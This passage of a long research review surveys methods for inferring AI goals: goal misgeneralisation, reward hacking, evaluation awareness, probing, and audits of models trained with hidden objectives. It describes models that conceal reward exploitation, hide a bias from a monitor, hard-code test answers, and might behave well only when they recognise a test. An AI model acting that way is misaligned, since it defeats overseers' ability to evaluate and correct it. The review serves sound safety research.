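
MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, and testers have to choose which variables the goal may concern. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that we might suspect of trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between two articles that a user is equally likely to click, and always picks the one that will make the user's tastes easier to predict. Its choices don't affect the number of clicks, so its MEG for clicks is zero. If the testers had recorded how the user's tastes changed, it would have scored 0.69 for every choice, the maximum for two options.

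The recommender's score of zero is correct for clicks, but it doesn't show that the recommender has no goal. More tests that record only clicks would give the same result. Recording everything wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any consistent behaviour would then fit some goal.

### How one move can change the score

Even with the right variables, MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the system reaches. Suppose two mice each start by entering one of two rooms. Both rooms contain nine pairs of doors, with a crumb of cheese behind one door of each pair. In the left room, either mouse would always pick the door with the crumb. In the right room, a smell of cat would make either mouse pick at random. The mice differ only in that the first goes left and the second goes right. With crumbs as the goal, the first mouse scores 9 × ln 2, or about 6.24, for its nine perfect choices,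 while the second scores zero.

If a tester carried the second mouse into the left room, it would collect crumbs just as well as the first. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores for this reason. They suggest, but leave to future work, that testers might tell true goals from spurious ones by changing the environment, since only a true goal should keep predicting the behaviour.

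### Goals that part after training

The best-known example of such a change comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, and it learned to do so reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

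The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill. In training, getting the coin and going right had required the same moves, and the agent had learned something closer to going right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system earns little reward in new situations but still acts competently, as if pursuing some other reward. To make this precise, they borrow the comparison by Orseau and colleagues and require the behaviour to be more probable for an agent with a goal than for a mechanical device.

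A success rate can make an agent that doesn't pursue a goal look like one that pursues it but often fails. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, even though it didn't seek the coin out and kept moving right past it. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

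In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training settled whether colour or shape should matter, and no test with yellow lines could have revealed which one guided the agent.

In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. The surplus distinguished collecting keys as a goal from collecting them to open chests, which the original maze could not have done.

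*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels where the intended goal and its rival call for different behaviour. In the paper's two tasks with cheese, agents from every training method did well on non-distinguishing levels, whatever mix of levels they had trained on. Some of these agents pursued the wrong goal on distinguishing levels.

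The remedy can be a small change to the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But a developer has to suspect that the coin's position matters before thinking of either change.

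In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about training environments that are ambiguous between two goals, meaning that both goals have the same optimal policies under all the conditions that training covers. If the goals require very different actions under other conditions, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal under those other conditions.

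One example is an agent that learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every verdict in training is right, the agent may learn either to report whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two behaviours differ only when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the developers can't include such cases in the training.

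This result shows that the wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods are more likely to produce some optimal agents than others. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are easier to learn, for instance because they depend on simpler features or bring more frequent rewards. In CoinRun this seems to have favoured the wrong goal, but in another environment the intended goal might be easier to learn.

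### A shortcut in language models

Similar evidence now exists for language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics word problems converted into multiple-choice questions with four options. They always rewarded correct answers, but in one version of the training the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

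Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, answered about 67% of the multiple-choice questions correctly after training on shuffled options. When the answer had always been A in training, it chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, which is close to guessing. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31% between the same two conditions. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems instead of using this shortcut.

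The models that took the shortcut may still have been able to do the mathematics. In one reply, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that one carton of juice cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. A language model judge found sound reasoning with a wrong choice in about 66% of this model's replies, although a stricter automatic check found it in only 19%.

The habit also carried over to a question about careers, where the options were to earn money by killing people or through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, and in none when it was option B. Swapping the options showed that the model favoured the letter A, but a tester who saw only the first version might have concluded that it favoured killing. Further training on shuffled mathematics questions reduced the 84% only to 70%. Mishra and colleagues warn that a model can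 look repaired on the kind of question it trained on and still use the shortcut elsewhere.

The researchers describe their experiment as a case of goal misgeneralisation, but it is doubtful whether always choosing A counts as a goal. The CoinRun agent needs skill to reach the end of each new level, whereas "answer A" is a fixed rule that a very simple device could follow. The researchers also made the shortcut as easy to learn as they could. Their results are good evidence that a perfect training record can be consistent with two very different policies, even in language models, but weaker evidence that language models acquire unintended goals.

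### A known goal with unknown beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that testers who are certain of a system's goal may still be unable to predict its choices. In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its goal is to maximise the number of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which can be 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type.

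In training, treatment 0 works for two of the five patient types and treatment 1 for three, so their expected utilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The system learns this and prefers treatment 1. It then has to treat patients who all take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1. Its choice for these patients depends on its world model, meaning its beliefs about how treatment, blood pressure and recovery affect each other. The table gives two world models that fit the training data equally well. Each cell shows first whether a patient recovers if given treatment 0, then whether the same patient recovers if given treatment 1 instead.

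| Type of patient | Blood pressure in training | Recovery in training | Pressure set to 1, first model | Pressure set to 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Expected utility | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

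The two models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was 1 all along. Their predictions for the other types differ because the training data never included outcomes for those patients at a blood pressure of 1. A system with the first model will choose treatment 1, and a system with the second will choose treatment 0. The two systems have the same goal and behaved identically in training.

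### How much the training data can rule out

Bellot and colleagues also work out the full range of beliefs that the data allow. For the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. This gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2, measured as a share of all patients. The other 60% might recover only with treatment 0, which would lower the lead to −0.4, or only with treatment 1, which would raise it to 0.8. Treatment 1's lead is therefore at least −0.4, and treatment 0's lead is at least −0.8. Since both limits are negative, an observer can't rule out either choice.

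The paper's first theorem extends this calculation to any change that fixes some variables at known values. An observer can rule out an option if and only if another option beats it even under the least favourable beliefs that fit the data. Otherwise, at least two world models fit the data and disagree about which option is better.

What an observer can conclude about the system's choice depends heavily on how common the new conditions were in training. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients had a blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 1 would cure 60 of those 80 and treatment 0 only 20. Even if the remaining 20 patients recovered only with treatment 0, treatment 1 would still cure 20 more patients overall, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose it.

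Prediction is much harder when the change is vague. Suppose the system moves to another hospital and learns that something different determines patients' blood pressure there, but not what it is. Bellot and colleagues prove in their third theorem that an observer then can't rule out any option, whatever the system did in training. Its beliefs about the new hospital could make either treatment look better by the largest possible margin.

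Some information about the new conditions helps. If the system and the observer both know that 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1's lead among all the new patients is at least −0.55 instead of −1, but this still doesn't exclude either treatment.

Some of a system's beliefs stay hidden even if the conditions never change. By one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if he or she would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues show that, however the system behaves, it could believe that the patient's group makes no difference, but it could also believe in a difference of any value in a range as wide as the whole utility scale. Behaviour therefore can't show that the system considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them anywhere near fair.

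### When the goal is uncertain too

These bounds assume that the observer knows the utility the system maximises. But the system may have acquired its own notion of recovery, which only partly agrees with the medical test the observer uses. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the bounds fall to −1 and the observer cannot rule anything out from behaviour in training.

The observer still gets some information if the medical test is only partly connected to the system's own notion of recovery. Suppose that when the test indicates recovery, the system's notion is also met at least 90% of the time. The bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the observer knows the utility exactly.

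Friedl and colleagues see a restriction here, because an agent may adopt a goal that is correlated with the intended one only in training. In the medical example, the restriction is milder than it sounds, because the calculation uses the connection only for patients whose blood pressure was already 1 and assumes the worst about all the others. However, this makes the bounds too wide to be of much use.

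### Optimal choices and accurate beliefs

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The system must correctly predict the effects of each of its decisions in training, which Bellot and colleagues call grounding, and must always choose the option that its world model ranks highest. Many of the models in the block test met neither condition, since they relied on single noisy measurements and stacked the wrong blocks. The observer must also have seen the results of every option, including those the system rarely picks.

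Relaxing these assumptions makes prediction harder. If the system's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard distance measure, the bounds in the medical example widen to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the system ignores small differences in utility, an observer can rule out an option only when another beats it by more than the system ignores. Real systems are therefore likely to be less predictable from behaviour alone than the theorems suggest.

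However, the bounds allow for every world model that fits the data. The second model in the table implies that raising the blood pressure of three types of patient makes treatment 0 work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, which a doctor might have good reason to dismiss. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten if the observer can assume something about the causes, for instance that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery once a third variable is taken into account. The theorems limit what an observer can infer from behaviour without such assumptions, and they don't give the probability of each remaining world model.

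### What more environments add

More varied data also tighten the bounds. Suppose a change will set every patient's blood pressure and diet to particular values, and only 20% of patients in ordinary training had both. How the other 80% would respond is then uncertain. If the system has also learned to treat patients in a trial that set everyone's blood pressure to that value, and half of them had the specified diet, the uncertain share drops to 50%. If it has learned from a trial that set both, its choice is fully predictable.

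Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that accept goals as instructions and do reasonably well at a wide range of multi-step goals. They prove that the policy of any such agent contains an approximately accurate model of its environment, and they give a procedure for recovering that model from the agent's behaviour.

We give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and observe which way it chooses. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a gate. We could ask the agent to press one of two buttons to bet on whether the gate will open more than 30 times, and then pull the lever 100 times. A competent agent makes the bet that is more likely to succeed. If it bets that the gate will open more than 30 times, but bets that it won't when we raise the number to 40, the gate probably opens on 30–40%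 of pulls. We can build a complete model of how the environment responds by asking similar questions about every action in every situation.

The recovered model gets more accurate as the agent fails less or manages longer goals. The table shows the largest error the theorem allows for an event whose true probability is one half.

| Steps in the longest goals | Success compared with the best possible agent | Largest error in the probability |
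|---|---|---|
| 101 | At least 90% | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | At least 90% | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | At least 10% | 0.07 |

An agent that usually fails can still reveal a good deal if its goals are long enough. In experiments with a small simulated environment, the recovered models were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, because it can act optimally without knowing any of the probabilities exactly.

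The observer supplies all the goals in this procedure, so it doesn't reveal an intrinsic goal. Richens and colleagues contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour in a known environment. This procedure instead uses known goals to infer how the environment works. An agent that makes the right bet about the lever shows that it knows how the lever works. But it would make the same bet whether it wanted to follow instructions or to earn approval, and the bet doesn't show what it would do without an instruction.

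The recovered model would not necessarily settle the medical example either. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, and the model covers only the effects of the agent's own actions. The two world models in the table give the same predictions for both treatments in training but different predictions for what happens when somebody else changes the patients' blood pressure. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with such changes requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment. If setting the blood pressure were one of the system's own actions, the procedure could cover it.

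### Tests that a model recognises

Researchers changed the coins, chests and blood pressure between training and test. But language models can often recognise when they are being tested, and this alone may affect their behaviour.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where each transcript came from. If we pick one transcript of each kind at random, the weakest models rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

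These scores, like others in this field, depend on the testing method. Questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. All the models also tended to judge transcripts of real use as more genuine if a Claude model had written the replies, so the choice of transcripts could change the ranking.

The benchmark tests whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would think of this unprompted. A model's written reasoning provides some evidence of unprompted recognition. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Probing and Steering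 Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood the exact purpose of such tests. The true rates may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model may recognise a test without changing what it does. But Li and colleagues note that it may behave well because it expects scrutiny, or badly because it believes that nothing real is at stake. It may also deliberately underperform, or exploit the test to get a better result. We therefore can't tell whether a model's score is too high or too low just from knowing that it recognised the test.

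A model's choices may depend on whether it believes it is being tested. If it recognises every test, there are no data on how it behaves in use when it believes the situation is real, just as the training data in the medical example had no cases of some patients at a blood pressure of 1. More tests would add data only about how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested.

A model with an unintended goal might misbehave in half of the situations it takes to be real, and never in a situation it takes to be a test. Its chance of passing ten independent tests then rises with the number it recognises, so passing them quickly becomes weaker evidence that it has no such goal.

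| Share of tests it recognises | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 90% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a model with an unintended goal would hide it in every test it recognised. Ten passes would then be strong evidence against such a goal if the model recognised none of the tests, weak evidence if it recognised 80% of them, and no evidence if it recognised them all. This is a worst-case assumption, and current models sometimes fail to tell tests from real use, so tests still provide some information. Records of real use can provide the missing evidence, but only once the model is in use.

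## What evidence from inside the model adds

A model that hides a goal in every test may still differ internally from a model without that goal. A language model processes text in successive stages, called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the activations and search them for information about the model's situation and plans. They can also change the activations and see whether the model then behaves differently.

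Arghal and colleagues tried both on the maze agent whose behaviour they had scored, so we can compare the two kinds of evidence on the same task.

### What the maze agent does

The researchers generated 300 grids, ten for each combination of five sizes (from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares) and six wall densities. The prompt asked the agent to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The share fell from 100% on grids without walls to 66.6% on those with the densest walls.

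To test whether the agent relied on accidental features of a grid, Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the difficulty. Over 300 pairs of original and altered grids, they found no significant difference in any measure.

This test may be less demanding than it looks. If the agent tended to drift right, and the goals in the original grids lay in all directions equally often, reflecting the grids would hurt its results about as often as it helped them, and the differences would cancel out. The size of the change on each grid, in either direction, would be more informative.

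The researchers also tested how the agent treats a key. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch the key first. It reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. In another set, there was a key but no door. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Few of its moves were wrong, but 75% of the wrong ones were towards the key. If its mistakes went in random directions, we would expect about half to be towards the key.

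In the last set, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs, a difference this small may be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the test with the useless key revealed a learned association that a score for reaching the goal would miss. But the association may also come from the prompt for these grids, which explains how keys open doors and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before opening one. The researchers could test this by removing that passage when a grid has no door.

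### A blurred map in the activations

To see what the model represents, the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some fact from a model's activations. They recorded the activations for the last three tokens before the model starts to reason and for three tokens just after it finishes. The probe takes these activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicts whether the square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, or lies outside the grid. Its predictions for all the squares make up a map.

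On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, labelled 39.1% of squares correctly. A probe with an intermediate layer of its own labelled 75.7% correctly, though its maps were blurred. It labelled 83–99% of goal squares as goals, depending on grid size, but it gave many neighbouring squares the same label and often missed walls. The square it rated most likely to contain the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

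Some trace of the grid is to be expected, because the whole grid is in the prompt. The positions of the agent and the goal survive better than the walls, which is more interesting. These positions matter for navigation, but so do walls. The symbols for the agent and the goal also appear only once each, which may make them easy to keep track of in any task. A useful control would give the model the same grids with an unrelated task, such as counting the walls, and test whether the map changes.

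### Whether the moves fit the map

An agent with a wrong map may make a bad move while trying to reach the goal, so Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

| Grid size | Moves that are optimal on the true grid | Moves that are optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that would be optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
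| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, the decoded map explained 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves. The researchers conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of these moves would fit the map by chance. In an open area, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to its goal, so many mistakes would fit even a map with the goal in a random place. The evidence is strongest on grids with few walls, where the decoded map accounted for 82–88% of wrong moves, compared with only 37% in the densest mazes.

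The agent's moves also fitted the true grid better than the decoded map, with averages of 86.9% and 82.5%. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true one, which suggests that the model encoded more information about the grid than the probe could recover.

Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to their choice of a single square for the agent and another for the goal, which ignores the blur. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. They take this as a sign that the agent plans under uncertainty about where things are. But adding candidates also makes more moves count as optimal. With ten possible goals around the agent, almost any move goes toward one of them, so the improvement is weak evidence on its own.

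### Plans before and after reasoning

The researchers then trained a larger probe to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. Its best version got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Activations from after reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, while those from before reasoning gave better predictions for five or more. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from a general picture of the grid towards the choice of the next move.

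The evidence for long plans is weak. The probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, against 0.1% for random guessing. But routes often continue in the same direction, so a probe that detected only the general direction of the goal could score well above 0.1% by predicting the same move five times. The prediction after reasoning is also limited evidence, because by then the model has usually settled on a move in its written reasoning, which can be read without a probe.

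These results best support the claim that the model used the abilities it has, since they offer an explanation other than lack of effort for some of its wrong moves. They are weaker evidence that it pursued this goal rather than another. The probes decode the position of the goal square, which is a fact about the grid that a model would also need to know if it wanted approval or had to avoid the square. The probes also don't show that the goal belongs to the model, because every prompt states it. The researchers trained and tested the probes on the same kind of grid, so it is unclear what the probes would find in other conditions.

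### Information that the model may not use

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Similarly, an observer could estimate how long a cake has been baking from the temperature of the kitchen, which rises while the oven is on, but the cook may rely only on a timer.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of two reasons for caution about probes. The other is that a powerful probe may learn to do the task itself. Arghal and colleagues checked for this second problem by varying the size of their plan probe. The largest version should have done best if the probe had been solving the maze, but the middle one did.

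Researchers can test whether a model uses information encoded in its activations by changing that information and checking whether the output changes to match. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, but researchers could decode the position of every piece from its activations. When they edited the activations to change the encoded colour of one piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it must have been using the information they changed.

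In a later study, researchers could decode the board with a simple linear probe only after they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The model represented the board differently from how they had first assumed. Someone looking for a goal in a model's activations may likewise be looking for the wrong variable.

Van Duijn and colleagues also describe an experiment that comes closer to showing a goal. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words become active before it starts the second line. Researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, and the model wrote a different second line. This is good evidence that a representation of the intended ending helps produce the words that lead up to it. The goal lasts for only one line, though, and the prompt called for a rhyme.

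Arghal and colleagues tried to change the maze agent's moves in a similar way. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They chose pairs in which no move was optimal in both grids and the model moved correctly in each. They then ran the model on one grid while replacing some of its activations with those from the other, a technique called activation patching. If the activations they replaced held the information that guided its choice, the model should make a move that suited the other grid.

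| What the researchers replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| Activations in one layer | The move changed in 0 of 456 runs |
| Activations in all layers at once | The move changed, but only for some positions in the text |
| Activations from a grid that called for the same move (a control) | The move stayed the same in 144 of 144 runs |

Replacing all the layers worked only for the text of the grid or for the token just before the answer. These successes show little about how the model navigates, because the first is close to giving the model the other grid and the second is close to giving it the other answer. No replacement worked at the point before reasoning where the probe produced its best maps.

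The model may still use the map the probe found there. It can look back at the original grid while it reasons, which would undo the effect of the replacement, and Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread over many layers. But their results show only a correlation between the map and the model's moves, not that the map guides them. Van Duijn and colleagues found that evidence of this kind is mostly absent for language models that act in a loop, partly because causal interventions require access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

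### Audits of models with a hidden objective

The maze agent's goal is in its prompt. To practise finding goals that no prompt mentions, researchers can train a hidden objective into a model and ask others to look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its training rewards and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model with a range of tools, and three teams found it.

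This is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few for comparing tools, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator and 56 models. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or steering conversations to make the user emotionally attached. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

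The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model that writes many different openings | 58.0% |
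| Simulated user messages, with a second model that varies the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (choosing the first words of the reply), with a second model that varies them | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering (pushing the activations towards honest answers) | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools do not look inside the model. Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate for these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same weaker training, and they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points for models with the stronger training.

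Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI, and the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. The investigator succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret and which showed features for AI governance and regulation. With an activation oracle, a second model that describes activations in words, the investigator succeeded in 14 runs. But two of the tools that work from outside the model each led to success in 15.

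The low average partly reflects the investigator's skill. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have found the behaviour with the same evidence, so the figures don't measure the tool alone.

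Honesty steering failed for a different reason. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Changing a model's activations can show that they affect its answers, but the new answers may still be false.

Internal tools may be more useful when a model gives misleading accounts of itself. *Pando* (2026) reports tests on models that were trained to follow known decision rules and that explained their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting the models worked at least as well as any internal method. Internal access helped only when a method isolated the features relevant to the decision, and most methods did not. For models with false or missing explanations, the paper singles out gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the output. Sheshadri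 and colleagues also cite an audit in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

None of these audits required investigators to establish why a model behaved as it did. An investigator succeeds in AuditBench by identifying the flattery, whether the model flatters people to achieve something or only out of habit.

### One goal in many mechanisms

A method of examining a model's internals may work for one model and fail for another. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, and that a single system may contain several such mechanisms. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. A probe trained to recognise one mechanism could easily miss the others.

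Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting artificial data points into two groups. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, the classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

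The weights may still determine the task even though the classifiers couldn't recognise it. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies it by −1 and then by −6. Their weights are very different, but they always give the same output. A classifier that sees only the separate weights would need many examples to learn that they are equivalent. Someone who multiplied each network's weights together, or ran each on a few inputs, would see it at once.

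Probes in language models mostly avoid this difficulty because they read the activations of one network as it processes different prompts. The weights stay the same, so a pattern of activations is much more likely to mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. The experiment differs in this respect from Xu and Rivera's method of training classifiers on activations, which Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, so it provides little evidence about whether a probe can find a goal within one language model. It is more relevant to whether a universal goal detector is possible, since a probe trained on one model may be useless on another.

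Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may depend partly on the environment. Their example is a mouse that learns to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing around, we would naturally say that the mouse is looking for cheese, even though nothing inside it distinguishes cheese from other yellow objects.

This is a good reason not to expect a complete description of a goal in the activations, but internal evidence is no less useful for prediction. If we found that the mouse's search depends on colour, we could predict that it would also approach a yellow toy, which we couldn't learn by watching it find cheese.

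A goal may also guide behaviour without any explicit representation of it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task instead of a particular goal. The closest equivalent in the maze agent is distance to the goal. Arghal and colleagues decoded this distance with an average error of about three steps, but they didn't test separately whether the agent uses it.

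### Testing a detector on known cases

To test a detector meant to find hidden goals from activations, researchers need models known to have such a goal and others known not to. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, researchers have to know what the model believes and is trying to do, which the detector is supposed to help them find out.

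The first difficulty is distinguishing strategy from reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may only have learned a habit of writing more critically about certain people. It is unclear whether a good detector should flag this behaviour.

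Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one test of honesty, the model plays an agent guarding classified documents and has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its posture and expression, as in a novel. This counts as dishonest in the test, although the model may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead anyone.

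A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem. Researchers could label a case as deceptive only when the model states an intention to deceive in its written reasoning. But a detector that does well on those cases might only be responding to the written words, and it could miss a model that doesn't write its intention down. Researchers could also look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention, but they would still have to know what it believes.

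Researchers could also train a known behaviour into a model, as in AuditBench, to make what they call a "model organism". They would then know what the model does, but not why. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably does so by reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A detector that recognised this model might still miss one that had a plan to deceive.

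Smith and colleagues recommend testing a model in closely related situations to see whether its behaviour changes with its beliefs. For example, a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining works. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. An internal detector depends on behavioural tests like these for its labels, so errors in the tests can carry over to the detector.

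The way researchers train a model organism also affects which tools seem to work. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the models from *Pando*. The *Pando* training had damaged the models' general abilities, so their chat quality scores averaged 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning had also become easy to tell apart from the original model's.

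The researchers trained new models on the same rules by a gentler method, which mostly avoided the damage. The logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the computation into words, improved most where general ability improved most. They found a similar pattern in 19 models from another collection, where the lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge.

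A damaged model can thus make a tool look worse than it is. Narrow training can also make a tool look better than it is, because it sometimes leaves traces of the new behaviour in a model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text. A tool that picked up these traces might find nothing in a model that had acquired an unwanted goal gradually during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own models and add that nobody knows which training method best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models.

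## Whether attributing agency requires internal evidence

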